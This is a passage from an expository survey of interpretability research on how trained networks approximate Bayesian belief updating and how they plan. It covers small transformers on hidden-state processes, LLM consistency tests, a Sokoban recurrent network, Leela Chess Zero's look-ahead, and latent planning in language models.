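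This finding alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because in the three-door process the belief state and the next-token probabilities determine each other. Any network that predicts well must therefore contain the belief state in some form just before its output. The steps by which the network computes the belief state reveal more about its algorithm.

### What attention computes instead

The exact update is recursive, since each belief state depends on the one before. Attention processes all positions at once, and in the first layer each earlier position holds only its own token and its place in the sequence, so there is no earlier belief state to update. A network with a fixed number of layers also cannot use one layer per update on sequences of any length. An attention head can only compute a weighted sum of one vector from each earlier token.

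Piotrowski and colleagues therefore worked out a constrained update that treats every token as separate evidence. If S is the tiger's current door and z₁ to z_d are the sounds so far,

constrained belief = P(S) + Σᵢ [ P(S | zᵢ) − P(S) ]

Each term in brackets is the correction that one sound would justify on its own. In the exact update, however, a sound's effect depends on the sounds before it. The table compares the two for x = 0.15 and α = 0.6.

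| Sounds heard, in order | Exact probability of door 1 | Constrained value for door 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Door 1, door 1 | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| Door 1, door 2 | 0.316 | 0.347 |
| Door 1 five times | 0.815 | 0.896 |

The constrained update counts repeated evidence too heavily, but it stays fairly close to the exact one as long as the sounds are unreliable.

In this process, each further step multiplies the effect of an old sound by 1 − 3x, which here is 0.55. Piotrowski and colleagues noticed that attention in their networks faded with distance at about this rate, whichever tokens were involved. They then assumed that the first layer implements the constrained update, and derived that vectors from the same token should all be parallel and that their lengths should vary inversely with certain attention weights. The trained networks matched these predictions closely. The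 activations after attention also formed the fractal that the constrained update predicts, which differs from the exact one.

If the tiger moves often enough that x is above 1/3, then 1 − 3x is negative, so a sound from door 1 makes that door less likely one step later and more likely two steps later. A single attention head cannot reproduce this alternation because attention weights cannot be negative, and networks with one head did perform worse on such processes. Networks with two heads recovered the right pattern by using one head for the positive contributions and the other for the negative ones.

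The theory did not fit everywhere. The input vectors at the first two positions pointed the opposite way from the prediction, which Piotrowski and colleagues could not explain. The constrained pattern matched well for α between 0.2 and 0.6 and less well outside that range. One likely reason is that the formula breaks down when evidence is strong. At α = 0.8, it gives a "probability" of 1.06 after two sounds from the same door.

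The layer's second operation, a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately, corrects most of the error, and the resulting activations match the exact belief states. This can work because attention mostly sends sequences that call for different beliefs to different points, so a function of the point alone can move each one to the right place. Nobody has yet described that function in detail. One layer with two heads was enough to predict the three-door process accurately at every setting tested.

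These results are among the best evidence that a trained network runs a simplified version of an ideal calculation rather than only producing similar outputs, because the approximation follows from a known limit of the architecture and its particular errors show up inside the network. How well a network approximates Bayes' rule also depends on its architecture. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal and Siddhartha R., 2025) tested small transformers on problems with too many cases to memorize. The transformers matched the exact posteriors to within 0.001 bits, while feed-forward networks of similar capacity did far worse.

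### Beliefs about several things at once

Three hidden states are easy to track, but exact updating becomes intractable when a state combines many variables. A tractable approximation is to keep a separate belief about each variable and ignore the correlations between them. For 40 yes-or-no variables, this takes 40 numbers instead of about a trillion.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether transformers keep a separate belief about each of several hidden processes or one joint belief about all of them. They ran five small processes in parallel and merged their outputs into a single token from a vocabulary of 432, so nothing in the data marked the separate parts. A joint belief would vary in 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 10. In the trained network, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation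 in activations, and the beliefs about different processes occupied nearly perpendicular directions.

When the processes are independent, keeping a separate belief about each one loses no information. Shai and colleagues made separate beliefs lose information by replacing some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, so the beliefs about the five processes become correlated. At every noise level, the networks' representations still had about 10 dimensions early in training. With heavy noise, the networks later added dimensions and predicted better. With 20% noise, they stayed close to the lower-dimensional form throughout training. Simple recurrent networks showed a similar tendency, though less clearly as they got larger.

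Training seems to produce the approximation first and make it more accurate only where that reduces the loss enough. But in these processes, too, each belief state corresponds to exactly one set of next-token probabilities. Showing that a network uses its beliefs requires changing them.

In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences produced by two simulated agents that respond to each other. Linear probes recovered the exact belief about each agent almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.992. The researchers then replaced the part of the activations that encoded the belief about one agent with the corresponding part from a different sequence. The network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what Bayes' rule recommends for the new combination of beliefs. Partial replacements had intermediate effects. This is causal evidence that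 the network uses its belief state as the theory requires, although the method did not work on every process the researchers tried.

Ehrlich and colleagues also found a case in which separate beliefs about each agent are not enough. When the networks see only one agent's outputs, the exact beliefs about the two agents become entangled, and representing them takes about 22 dimensions instead of 8. The networks also used more dimensions, 27 on average instead of 16.

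### Memorizing and generalizing predictors

In all these experiments, the training data came from a single known process. A network trained on many sources also needs a prior over sources, and more than one choice is reasonable. The prior could assign probability only to the sources seen in training, or also to new sources of the same general kind.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues studied this choice in three settings in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025). In the simplest, the network predicts the next ball drawn from an unknown urn, where each urn has its own mix of ball types. In the second, the network infers a linear relationship from examples, and in the third it learns labels for noisy items. They varied D, the number of different tasks in training, from run to run.

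A memorizing predictor applies Bayes' rule to only the D training tasks, while a generalizing predictor applies it to the whole distribution those tasks came from. Suppose each task is an urn of balls in two colours, and training used two urns, one with 30% red balls and the other with 60%. After nine red balls in ten draws, the memorizing predictor assigns almost all its probability to the second urn, so it gives red a probability of 0.60 on the next draw. The generalizing predictor, which starts with equal probability on every mix, gives (9 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.83.

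The memorizing predictor has the lower loss on the training tasks, so the basic argument about log loss implies that the network should converge on it. Networks trained on few tasks did, but those trained on many behaved like the generalizing predictor. With intermediate numbers of tasks, networks often generalized first and later shifted towards memorizing.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain this pattern by treating training itself as Bayesian updating between the two predictors. The generalizing predictor is simpler, so it starts with a higher prior. The memorizing one fits the data better and gains ground as training goes on. After N training steps, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorizing is

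γ · N^(1−a) · ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)

ΔL is the amount by which memorizing lowers the average loss. ΔK is the penalty for the memorizing predictor's greater complexity, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimate from how far ordinary compression software can shrink each predictor's code and data. They convert the odds into weights and predict that the network's output will be the weighted average of the two predictors' outputs. They fit the formula's three free parameters (γ, a and an exponent inside ΔK) to some of the training runs and then predict outputs under other conditions.

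| Setting | Measure of agreement with the networks' predictions | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | Rank correlation | 0.97 |
| Linear regression | R² | 0.97 |
| Classification | Share of matching answers | 0.92 |

The formula also predicts when a network will switch. The odds are even at

N* = ( ΔK(D) / (γ · ΔL(D)) )^(1/(1−a))

More tasks mean more to memorize, so ΔK rises. They also cover the space of possible tasks more densely, so the advantage ΔL shrinks. Because the exponent is greater than 1, the switching time should grow faster than in proportion to D. If a were 0.5, for instance, doubling the ratio in brackets would quadruple the time. The switching time did grow this way in the urn experiments, although the last two switches departed from the predicted times. Wurgaft and colleagues attribute this to how they lowered the learning rate during training. Wider networks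 also memorized more readily, as though the penalty on complexity were weaker for them.

Wurgaft and colleagues studied only outputs and did not look inside the networks. The networks' predictions come close to one of two ideal calculations, each with a definite prior, or to a blend of both. The account of training as a choice between hypotheses is an as-if explanation, since nothing in gradient descent computes posterior odds. It is still informative, because three parameters had to fit many runs and the formula's predictions could have failed. But it covers only tasks with two serious candidate hypotheses and sequences like those in training.

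Some researchers had called the generalizing predictor non-Bayesian because it is not optimal for the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that researchers should ask under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. This approach is reasonable if the assumptions are fixed in advance, as the two priors were here.

### Tests that any prior must pass

Some tests of Bayesian prediction do not depend on the choice of prior. If the order of the data carries no information, as with repeated tosses of one coin, an exact Bayesian predictor must ignore that order. Its prediction for the next toss must also equal its prediction for any later toss, averaged over the possible outcomes in between, which is called the martingale property.

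The generalizing predictor passes this test. After nine reds in ten draws, it gives red a probability of 10/12. If it draws an imaginary ball from this prediction and updates on it, the probability becomes 11/13 after a red ball and 10/13 after any other. The average is (10/12)(11/13) + (2/12)(10/13), which is again 10/12. If the average differed from the original prediction, the predictor would be learning from data it had generated itself.

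*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) applied the test to Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models up to GPT-4. Given 50 coin tosses, the models generated more, and the researchers checked whether the averages stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor. Most models passed when they generated 25 more tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception, but violations were more common with 100. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed one of the main tests. In a plain-text task about symptoms and diseases, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed.

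The models' uncertainty should also shrink at a known rate as they see more data, but in some cases it shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had little data. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

That conclusion is right for exact Bayesian prediction, but it doesn't show how good the approximation is, because small errors accumulate in a long generated sequence. Falck and colleagues themselves note that a model with a 1% chance of making an error at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one within 100 steps. They also suggest that the further training that turned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 into assistants may have made them less consistent.

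Chlon and colleagues accept the violations and measure how much they matter for prediction. They prove that the average loss from using one arbitrary order of the examples equals the loss of a predictor that averages over all orders, plus an extra amount that is zero only if order makes no difference. They then give two Qwen2.5 models sequences of 256 random symbols.

| Task | Extra loss, 7 billion weights | Extra loss, 14 billion weights |
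|---|---|---|
| Two symbols | 0.020 bits | 0.011 bits |
| Four symbols | 0.039 bits | 0.022 bits |

Before scoring, the researchers mixed a uniform distribution into the models' predictions at 1% weight to avoid extreme penalties. The models were also closer to the Bayesian predictor than to a predictor that repeats the observed frequencies, especially after few examples, when the frequency predictor gives no probability to symbols that have not yet appeared. The order effects came from positional encoding, the part of the input that marks each token's place.

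The two studies are compatible, since the models break a rule that every exact Bayesian must obey but still make one-step predictions close to Bayesian ones. Whether the predictions are close enough depends on the decision. With two symbols, the smaller model's probabilities were off by about four percentage points on average. That hardly affects log loss, but in the original tiger problem, opening a door has positive expected value only if the agent's belief that the door is safe is above 0.909. An agent whose belief should be 0.89 would open the door too early if its estimate were four points too high.

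### From coin tosses to statements about the world

Language models also process evidence about authors, diseases and other people's intentions, for which nobody can compute the correct posterior. Researchers can still check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured the probabilities that models assign to phrases in short texts. For example, a speaker says that they prefer reading social observers and then names a favourite author. By Bayes' rule, after the remark the model should multiply its odds of Jane Austen over William Shakespeare by the probability it assigns to the remark from an Austen admirer, divided by the probability it assigns to the remark from a Shakespeare admirer.

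Across 6,460 such comparisons, actual and correct shifts correlated positively in every model, and more strongly in larger ones. In the Llama 3 family, the correlation was 0.66 for the model with about 1 billion weights and 0.74 for the one with 8 billion. All models updated too little. The larger Llama's shifts were on average about 46% of the right size on a logarithmic scale, so evidence that should multiply the odds by 8 would multiply them by only about 2.6. Part of this shortfall may come from the method, since the probability of a particular wording is an imperfect measure of belief in what it expresses. The study covered only models without assistant training, up to about 15 billion weights.

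In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) used linear probes to predict facts such as an opponent's card or strategy from the internal activations of larger models playing games with hidden information. The models included Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights. In four of five tests, the probes were more accurate than the model's own answers to direct questions. For some quantities, a probe of the same kind given only the raw game record did little better than chance, so the model must have done part of the inference.

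The decoded beliefs systematically relied too much on the first and most recent rounds, became less accurate when the inference took more steps, and drifted away from Bayes' rule in long games. The models also used them poorly. Choosing the best action given the decoded beliefs would have raised the payoff in about 95% of games. Changing the activations to represent a different belief only weakly affected the chosen action, so "belief" is a generous term for what was decoded. The probes were trained on the true answers and may extract information that the model never uses, unlike the belief states that Ehrlich and colleagues changed in their small networks.

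The triangles seen in small networks have been hard to find in language models. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched the activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, for groups of features that form such shapes. Five of 13 candidates, and none of three random control groups, passed a test of whether a position within the shape predicts the next token better than any single feature does. Only one of the five also steered the model's text more strongly than any control when Levinson changed the position. Its corners seemed to stand for first, second and third person, though the second-person corner was hard to confirm. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that language models' estimates from streams of numbers lie on curved surfaces, so a probe or an intervention that assumes straight lines can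 miss part of the structure.

The argument from log loss and the restriction on what one attention layer can compute apply to language models of any size, but the detailed mechanisms found in the small networks may not occur in larger models. The small networks had practically unlimited data from processes with a few hidden states, for which exact updating takes a handful of multiplications. Those experiments show how a transformer approximates an easy calculation under an architectural restriction. They do not test what it does when the exact posterior is intractable, as it presumably is for most human-written text.

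## How networks trained on games plan

An agent choosing an action needs accurate beliefs about the present state, and it also has to work out what each action would lead to. Games are a good place to look for such calculations inside trained networks because the rules are exact and a computer can often find the best move. The most detailed evidence comes from networks that play chess and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

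### What counts as planning

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines planning as forming sequences of possible future actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and choosing actions accordingly. This definition covers networks trained by model-free reinforcement learning, which learn from reward without any built-in model of how actions change the environment. DeepMind's MuZero, in contrast, has both a separate component for predicting the results of moves and a search procedure that its designers wrote.

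Neither good play nor a written plan is enough to show that a network plans. The planning may have happened in advance, as it did for the counter in the tiger game, and the written plan may not be what produced the move. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a language model, trained by reinforcement learning, that places Xs and Os on a three-by-three board. In one position it wrote out a plan to force a win and made the best possible move, but it had miscounted the pieces. In another, it described a board with six empty squares as having one and again chose the best move, which it could not have found by reasoning from that description.

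As with beliefs, evidence of planning has to come from inside the network. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) set a stricter standard for search. A system searches if it generates several partial or complete plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes, and selects the plan with the highest value. A system that keeps improving a single plan would be planning without searching.

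### Plans inside a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid of floor and walls and pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The standard training levels have four boxes and a playable area of eight by eight squares. Finishing a level earns 10 points, each box on a target earns 1, and each step subtracts 0.1.

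The network in these studies, called a DRC, has three recurrent layers. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each layer. A layer updates these numbers by combining them with the numbers at nearby squares, using the same weights everywhere. All three layers run three times per game step, and each round is called a "tick". The network therefore does nine layers of computation in sequence before each action, and its memory carries over to the next step. It has no built-in world model or search procedure.

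Bush and colleagues trained a DRC on 250 million steps of play and then tested whether its internal state encoded two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either answer can also be "never". They trained linear probes to predict these facts from the 32 numbers that one layer stores for each square. The probes did far better than similar probes given the board itself, so the network had already computed much of the information needed for the predictions. Adding the numbers for the surrounding squares hardly helped. Across the whole board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, with occasional gaps.

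Some of these routes changed in ways that suggest the network was evaluating them. In one level, it first planned to push a box along an obvious but blocked route, then switched to a longer one. In another, it changed which box would go to which target. A few chosen examples cannot show how often this happens. Bush and colleagues also tested directly whether the plans control behaviour.

The researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one, either for the agent or for a box. The network normally takes the short route. To redirect it, they changed its memory to mark the squares on the short route as "never" and the start of the long route with the direction needed to follow it. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made changes of similar size in random directions.

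| Layer changed | Agent takes the long route | Random control | Box takes the long route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random controls varied widely, but on average the intended changes worked much better in every layer.

These levels were simple, so Taufeeque and colleagues ran a similar test on difficult standard levels. Changing the planned direction of a box changed its actual direction in 49% of cases, or 82.5% if they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success when any of them worked. Many failures seem to have happened because the new direction would have led to an obvious dead end. Changing the agent's own planned direction worked only 7% of the time, or 21% when any of the three alternatives could count. The plan therefore seems to consist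 mainly of routes for the boxes. It also extends far ahead, since their probe predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened.

The network's plan improves with more computation. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps, giving the network 15 extra ticks of computation, its plan came closer to what the agent eventually did. Among versions of the network saved during the first 50 million steps of training, those with clearer plans also solved more levels when given extra time.

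### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out from a DRC's weights how it constructs these routes, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Each of the network's three layers has 32 numbers per square, which makes 96 channels in total. Each channel works like a map of the board. They classed 59 of the channels as path channels. In a path channel for "right", for example, a high value at a square means the agent will push a box on that square to the right. The other 37 channels mostly store the next action or the positions of objects, or have no clear meaning.

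To test this classification, they erased the information a group of channels had carried over from earlier steps, leaving only what the network could recompute from the current board. Erasing the path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, and erasing the others lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 path channels, the same number as in the other group, still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels only partly explains the gap.

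Suppose a box stands in a straight corridor, a few squares to the left of a target. Some of the network's weights put positive values near boxes and targets in the "right" channel. Other weights, called plan extension kernels, copy these values along the corridor, forward from the box and backward from the target, until the two chains meet. This bidirectional search runs for several boxes at once. Another set of kernels adds turns by copying values from one direction's channel to another's. These kernels are weaker than the ones for straight lines, so a route tends to turn only when it can't continue straight.

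The kernels encode where a box ends up after each push, so they contain part of a transition model. Walls also affect where a box can go, and the network represents them with negative values that stop a route from continuing into them. The extension kernels copy negative values as well as positive ones, so a route that hits a wall gradually disappears, starting from its far end.

In one large level, the chain from the target reached a junction and continued straight up, since that was the stronger option. It then had to turn right and ran into a wall. Negative values spread back along the route and weakened it at the junction, and the other branch grew into the correct solution. When the researchers forced the values near the wall to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall. This is good evidence that the negative values prune blocked routes.

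If two routes lead away from the same square, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger one is left. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but one gained a slight advantage and the other soon became inactive. Removing the connections between the two channels left both routes active. Separate long-term channels do not compete in this way, and they let the network store a later push in one direction while the agent still has to push another box across the same square in a different direction.

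The network also tends to choose short routes without calculating their length. Each tick extends a route by only a few squares, so the shorter of two routes usually connects first and suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to get the agent to take the longer route. They found the same main mechanisms in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

### Buying time, and failing anyway

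At the start of a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. It loses 0.1 points per step by "pacing" this way, and the board doesn't change. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) concluded that the agent paces to gain computation. Its plans were less accurate than usual when it began a circle, and they improved about 60% faster per step than at comparable moments in other games. Making the network wait for six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles. When the researchers retrained the network with the option to stand still for a smaller penalty, standing still replaced much of the circling.

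Pacing can raise the network's expected score despite the penalty for each step. The study's success rates and average scores imply that solving a level earns roughly 20 points more than failing it, partly because a failed attempt loses points until time runs out. Six steps of pacing lose 0.6 points, so they raise the expected score if they increase the chance of success by more than about three percentage points. On medium-difficulty levels, six penalty-free waiting steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. The network thus behaves roughly as if it were weighing the value of computation, although reinforcement learning could produce this habit without any such calculation.

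After two billion steps of training, the network solved 99.3% of ordinary levels and 76.6% of medium ones. A network without recurrence solved 59.4% of the medium levels, despite having more than twice as many weights. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which suggests that no amount of training would make such a network reliable on all large levels. A normal game lasts at most 120 steps, or 360 ticks, which is too few for the exponential search that the hardest levels may require. PSPACE-completeness explains little about the network's remaining failures, however, because the proof concerns boards of unlimited size.

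A common failure is acting greedily. On levels that the network solved only with extra waiting time, without that time it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early, which could block the other boxes. Once a level becomes unsolvable, the network walks in circles until time runs out.

Long routes cause a different problem. The network solved zigzag corridors on boards up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on larger ones, however much time it had. The 2025 study by Taufeeque and colleagues found that multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25, and multiplying them by 1.4 let it solve a 40-by-40 level. The method of building routes was therefore sound, but training on small boards had left the signal too weak to keep a long route stable.

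A version of the network adapted to boards of any size was tested on a public collection of levels. It solved 221 of 486 levels that fit within the familiar dimensions and 64 of 484 that were both wider and taller. These figures probably understate what the network's plans could achieve, because the adapted output layer matched the original network's choices only about 78% of the time on medium levels.

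### Look-ahead in chess

The Sokoban network can improve its plan over many steps, but a chess network without search has only one forward pass. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for signs of future moves inside Leela Chess Zero's network, with its external search switched off. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million weights. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine what it stores for a particular square.

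"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In each puzzle, the player makes a move, the opponent replies, and the player makes a follow-up move. If Leela looks ahead, information about the follow-up move should affect its choice of the first move.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues altered a detail of each position so that Leela's preferred move changed but the weaker network's output hardly did. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered position into the original. The effect was unusually large when that square was the destination of the follow-up move. In one middle layer, copying its activations was enough on average to lower the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Even the most influential unrelated square would have lowered it only to about 37%.

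One attention head carries information from the destination of the follow-up move to the destination of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one of its 4,096 attention weights to zero lowered the odds of the correct move enough to turn a 50% probability into 18% or less. Other heads connect squares according to how knights, bishops or rooks move, which amounts to part of a transition model. A probe identified the follow-up move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

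These results come from difficult positions that Leela gets right, so they do not show how much look-ahead contributes to ordinary play. They also concern a single line of moves. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the player's third and fourth moves (the fifth and seventh, counting the opponent's replies). Probes were less accurate for later moves, and for the fourth move they did only somewhat better than probes on an untrained network.

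Cruz also examined 609 puzzles in which Leela was about equally likely to choose either of two good moves. Disrupting the follow-up square of one move's line often made Leela more likely to choose the other move. This suggests that the network represents both lines. It is weaker evidence that the network compares their values, because move probabilities add up to one, so making one of the two leading moves less likely tends to make the other more likely.

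These measurements may not show that Leela looks ahead in the ordinary sense. The network may have learned many patterns that span several moves, such as a sacrifice that works when a rook can later reach a certain square. That square would then affect the output even if the network never worked through the moves. A general look-ahead algorithm should handle unfamiliar positions better than learned patterns would, but these experiments did not test that.

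Cruz found mixed evidence that the network uses a reusable procedure. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified handles similar arrangements of destination squares whether they occur in the next few moves or later in the line. But this head matters more when the line ends in checkmate, another head matters more when it doesn't, and some types of puzzle depend on neither. Cruz concedes that the results could reflect either planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

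### When the output overrides the look-ahead

A network with a working look-ahead mechanism can still choose the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* extends to Leela the logit lens, a technique that shows the move a network would choose if its remaining layers contributed nothing. In 8,648 puzzles, the lens showed the correct move at a middle layer, but the network's final choice was a different move. The count includes only puzzles where the network also favoured the player's later moves in the solution once the earlier ones were on the board.

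Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. Probes identified the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles that Leela solved. The two groups differ in the kind of move they require. In 87.3% of the overridden puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela plays a quiet move instead.

The network's late layers increasingly favour safe positions. To find out whether this causes the mistakes, the researchers changed its late activations so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the overridden puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

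Leela also has a value head, a second output that estimates who will win. The researchers applied it to the positions after the correct move and after the move Leela had chosen. In 97.0% of the overridden puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move as better. The network can therefore identify the better outcome when given each resulting position as input, but a single forward pass does not always use that ability to choose between moves. Comparing the two positions takes an extra pass for each, which is a simple form of external search.

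The training objective doesn't explain the mistakes either, because on these puzzles the search that Leela's network learns to imitate devoted 93.1% of its effort to the correct move. The preference for safety seems to be a rule that usually works but fails in unusual positions. In a tournament between versions of the network, removing the last layer lowered its rating from 2268 to 1670, so the layer that does much of the overriding also greatly improves play.

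The middle layers may find some correct answers without look-ahead. The researchers cut the crucial attention connection in overridden puzzles where look-ahead was present and the second-last layer still preferred the right move. The right move stopped being the top choice in only 29.9% of them. Most of the solutions are checks or captures, which simpler rules could also favour. Steering also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it must do more than uncover answers the network had already found.

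### Foraging with incomplete information

In chess and Sokoban, the player sees the whole board. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied a harder setting in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, where agents search for food and water, sleep, and avoid predators in an area of 96 by 96 squares. An agent sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it, and food runs out where it has eaten. It earns reward by keeping its health, food, water and energy above half. The agents used recurrent networks without a world model.

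The agents first explored in widening loops and later returned directly to places where they had found food. Of these, they preferred places they had visited recently, where they had seen more prey and fewer predators, and where they had eaten less often. An agent that predicted the consequences of each trip might choose this way, but so might one that had learned a good rule for scoring remembered places.

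A linear decoder could estimate an agent's position up to 50 to 100 steps in the past or future from the agent's memory. Simmons-Edler and colleagues interpret this as implicit planning. However, the agents were also trained to estimate their own current position. Without that training objective, the decoder did no better than chance, and the agents performed worse in large areas but not in small ones. An agent's position and usual habits may also be enough to predict roughly where it will go, even if it has no plan. The researchers did not change the decoded future positions to see whether the agent would go somewhere else, so this is much weaker evidence than the Sokoban interventions.

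### Whether the networks compare expected values

A search algorithm needs a way to represent states, a transition model, a rule for deciding which possibilities to explore, and a value function for choosing between them. The table compares the evidence for the parts of ideal planning that go beyond representing the current state.

| Part of ideal planning | Sokoban network | Leela without external search | Foraging agents |
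|---|---|---|---|
| Transition model | Partial, visible in the weights | Partial, in heads that follow piece movements | Not shown |
| Exploring future actions | Routes grow from boxes and targets | Future moves affect the choice, with weaker signs of a second line | Future positions decodable, but no test of their effect |
| Pruning | Shown by intervention | Not shown | Not shown |
| Choosing by expected value | Local competition between routes | Not shown within one forward pass | Not shown |

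Whether the Sokoban network searches depends on how closely its local competition resembles a comparison of values. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) concluded with low confidence that it does not search in their strict sense. They could not find a separate value for each plan, and the waiting time needed for a level did not track the number of positions a standard search program had to examine.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) are more favourable, arguing that the path channels work somewhat like a value function, since targets increase a route's activation and obstacles reduce it. On this basis, they call the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. But the activations do not fall as a route gets longer, even though every step lowers the score, and the competition between directions has built-in biases. The network reliably selects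 among partial routes, but nobody has shown that it adds up the rewards each complete plan would bring.

We also cannot learn from Sokoban or chess whether a network calculates expectations. Both games are deterministic, and Sokoban has no opponent, so the network can find the best plan without assigning probabilities. An ideal agent in an uncertain world has to weigh a likely small reward against an unlikely large one. The foraging environment requires such choices, but the evidence about its agents' internal calculations is weaker than the evidence for Sokoban or chess.

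A better test would combine the two kinds of study. Researchers could train a network on a puzzle in which each route has its own chance of being blocked, and locate the network's internal estimates of those chances. They could then change one estimate while keeping the routes and rewards fixed. If the network compares expected values, it should switch routes near the point where two routes have equal expected value, and that point should move when the rewards change.

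## How language models plan

A language model can plan in its activations, where information about a later word can influence the words before it. It can also plan in its chain of thought, by writing possible actions and their consequences before choosing one. Researchers have found evidence of both, but most of the plans were short, and the models made little use of the longer ones they wrote. Agents built on the latest models nevertheless complete long tasks, so it matters how much advance planning such tasks need.

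### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

A model that is about to name a profession has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use such cases to test for latent planning, which happens in the model's activations without any written plan. Under their criteria, forward planning requires an internal representation of a word that causes the model to write that word more than one token later. Backward planning requires that the same representation also cause the model to write something beforehand that makes the word fit.

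Using a probe to predict a future word from the activations satisfies neither condition. If a model only ever wrote 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many tokens ahead even though the model planned nothing. Forward planning can also occur alone. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "Texas", but it would write "is" regardless of the capital's name.

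Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The best continuation is "an accountant", but "a" is the more common article, so a model that ignores the noun that follows will usually choose the wrong article.

| Size of Qwen-3 model, in weights | Writes "an" where it belongs | Features for the coming noun |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never | Seldom active |
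| 4 and 8 billion | Sometimes, more often in the larger model | Far more active when the model succeeds |
| 14 billion | More than 80% of the time | Active whether or not it succeeds |

The smaller models could often predict what was coming. In a similar test with verbs, models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog was left, but they still produced phrases like "there are 1 dog".

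To trace the cause, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, auxiliary networks that represent a layer's computation with a small number of active features, each ideally standing for one concept. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is", before any article, and they activated other features that favour "an". Setting the noun features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". Multiplying them by five in cases where a model had failed made it much better at choosing "an", even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither change had much effect on nouns that take "a", which is already the models' default.

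Most of the noun features' influence on "an" passes through intermediate features for the article, rather than coming directly from the two words often occurring together. When Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, which blocks indirect effects, the interventions worked much less well. The models also planned in "there is 1 dog left", where it is less plausible that they treat the phrase as one long word, as they might with "an accountant". This is good evidence of backward planning, though the plan is only two words long. A Spanish version, with "el" and "la", was less successful.

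### Rhyming couplets

A model has to prepare a rhyme further ahead. In 2025, Anthropic examined how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed these features, the model ended the line with other words more often, and the wording before the rhyme changed too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". These interventions satisfy both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. But *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) points out that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one proprietary model.

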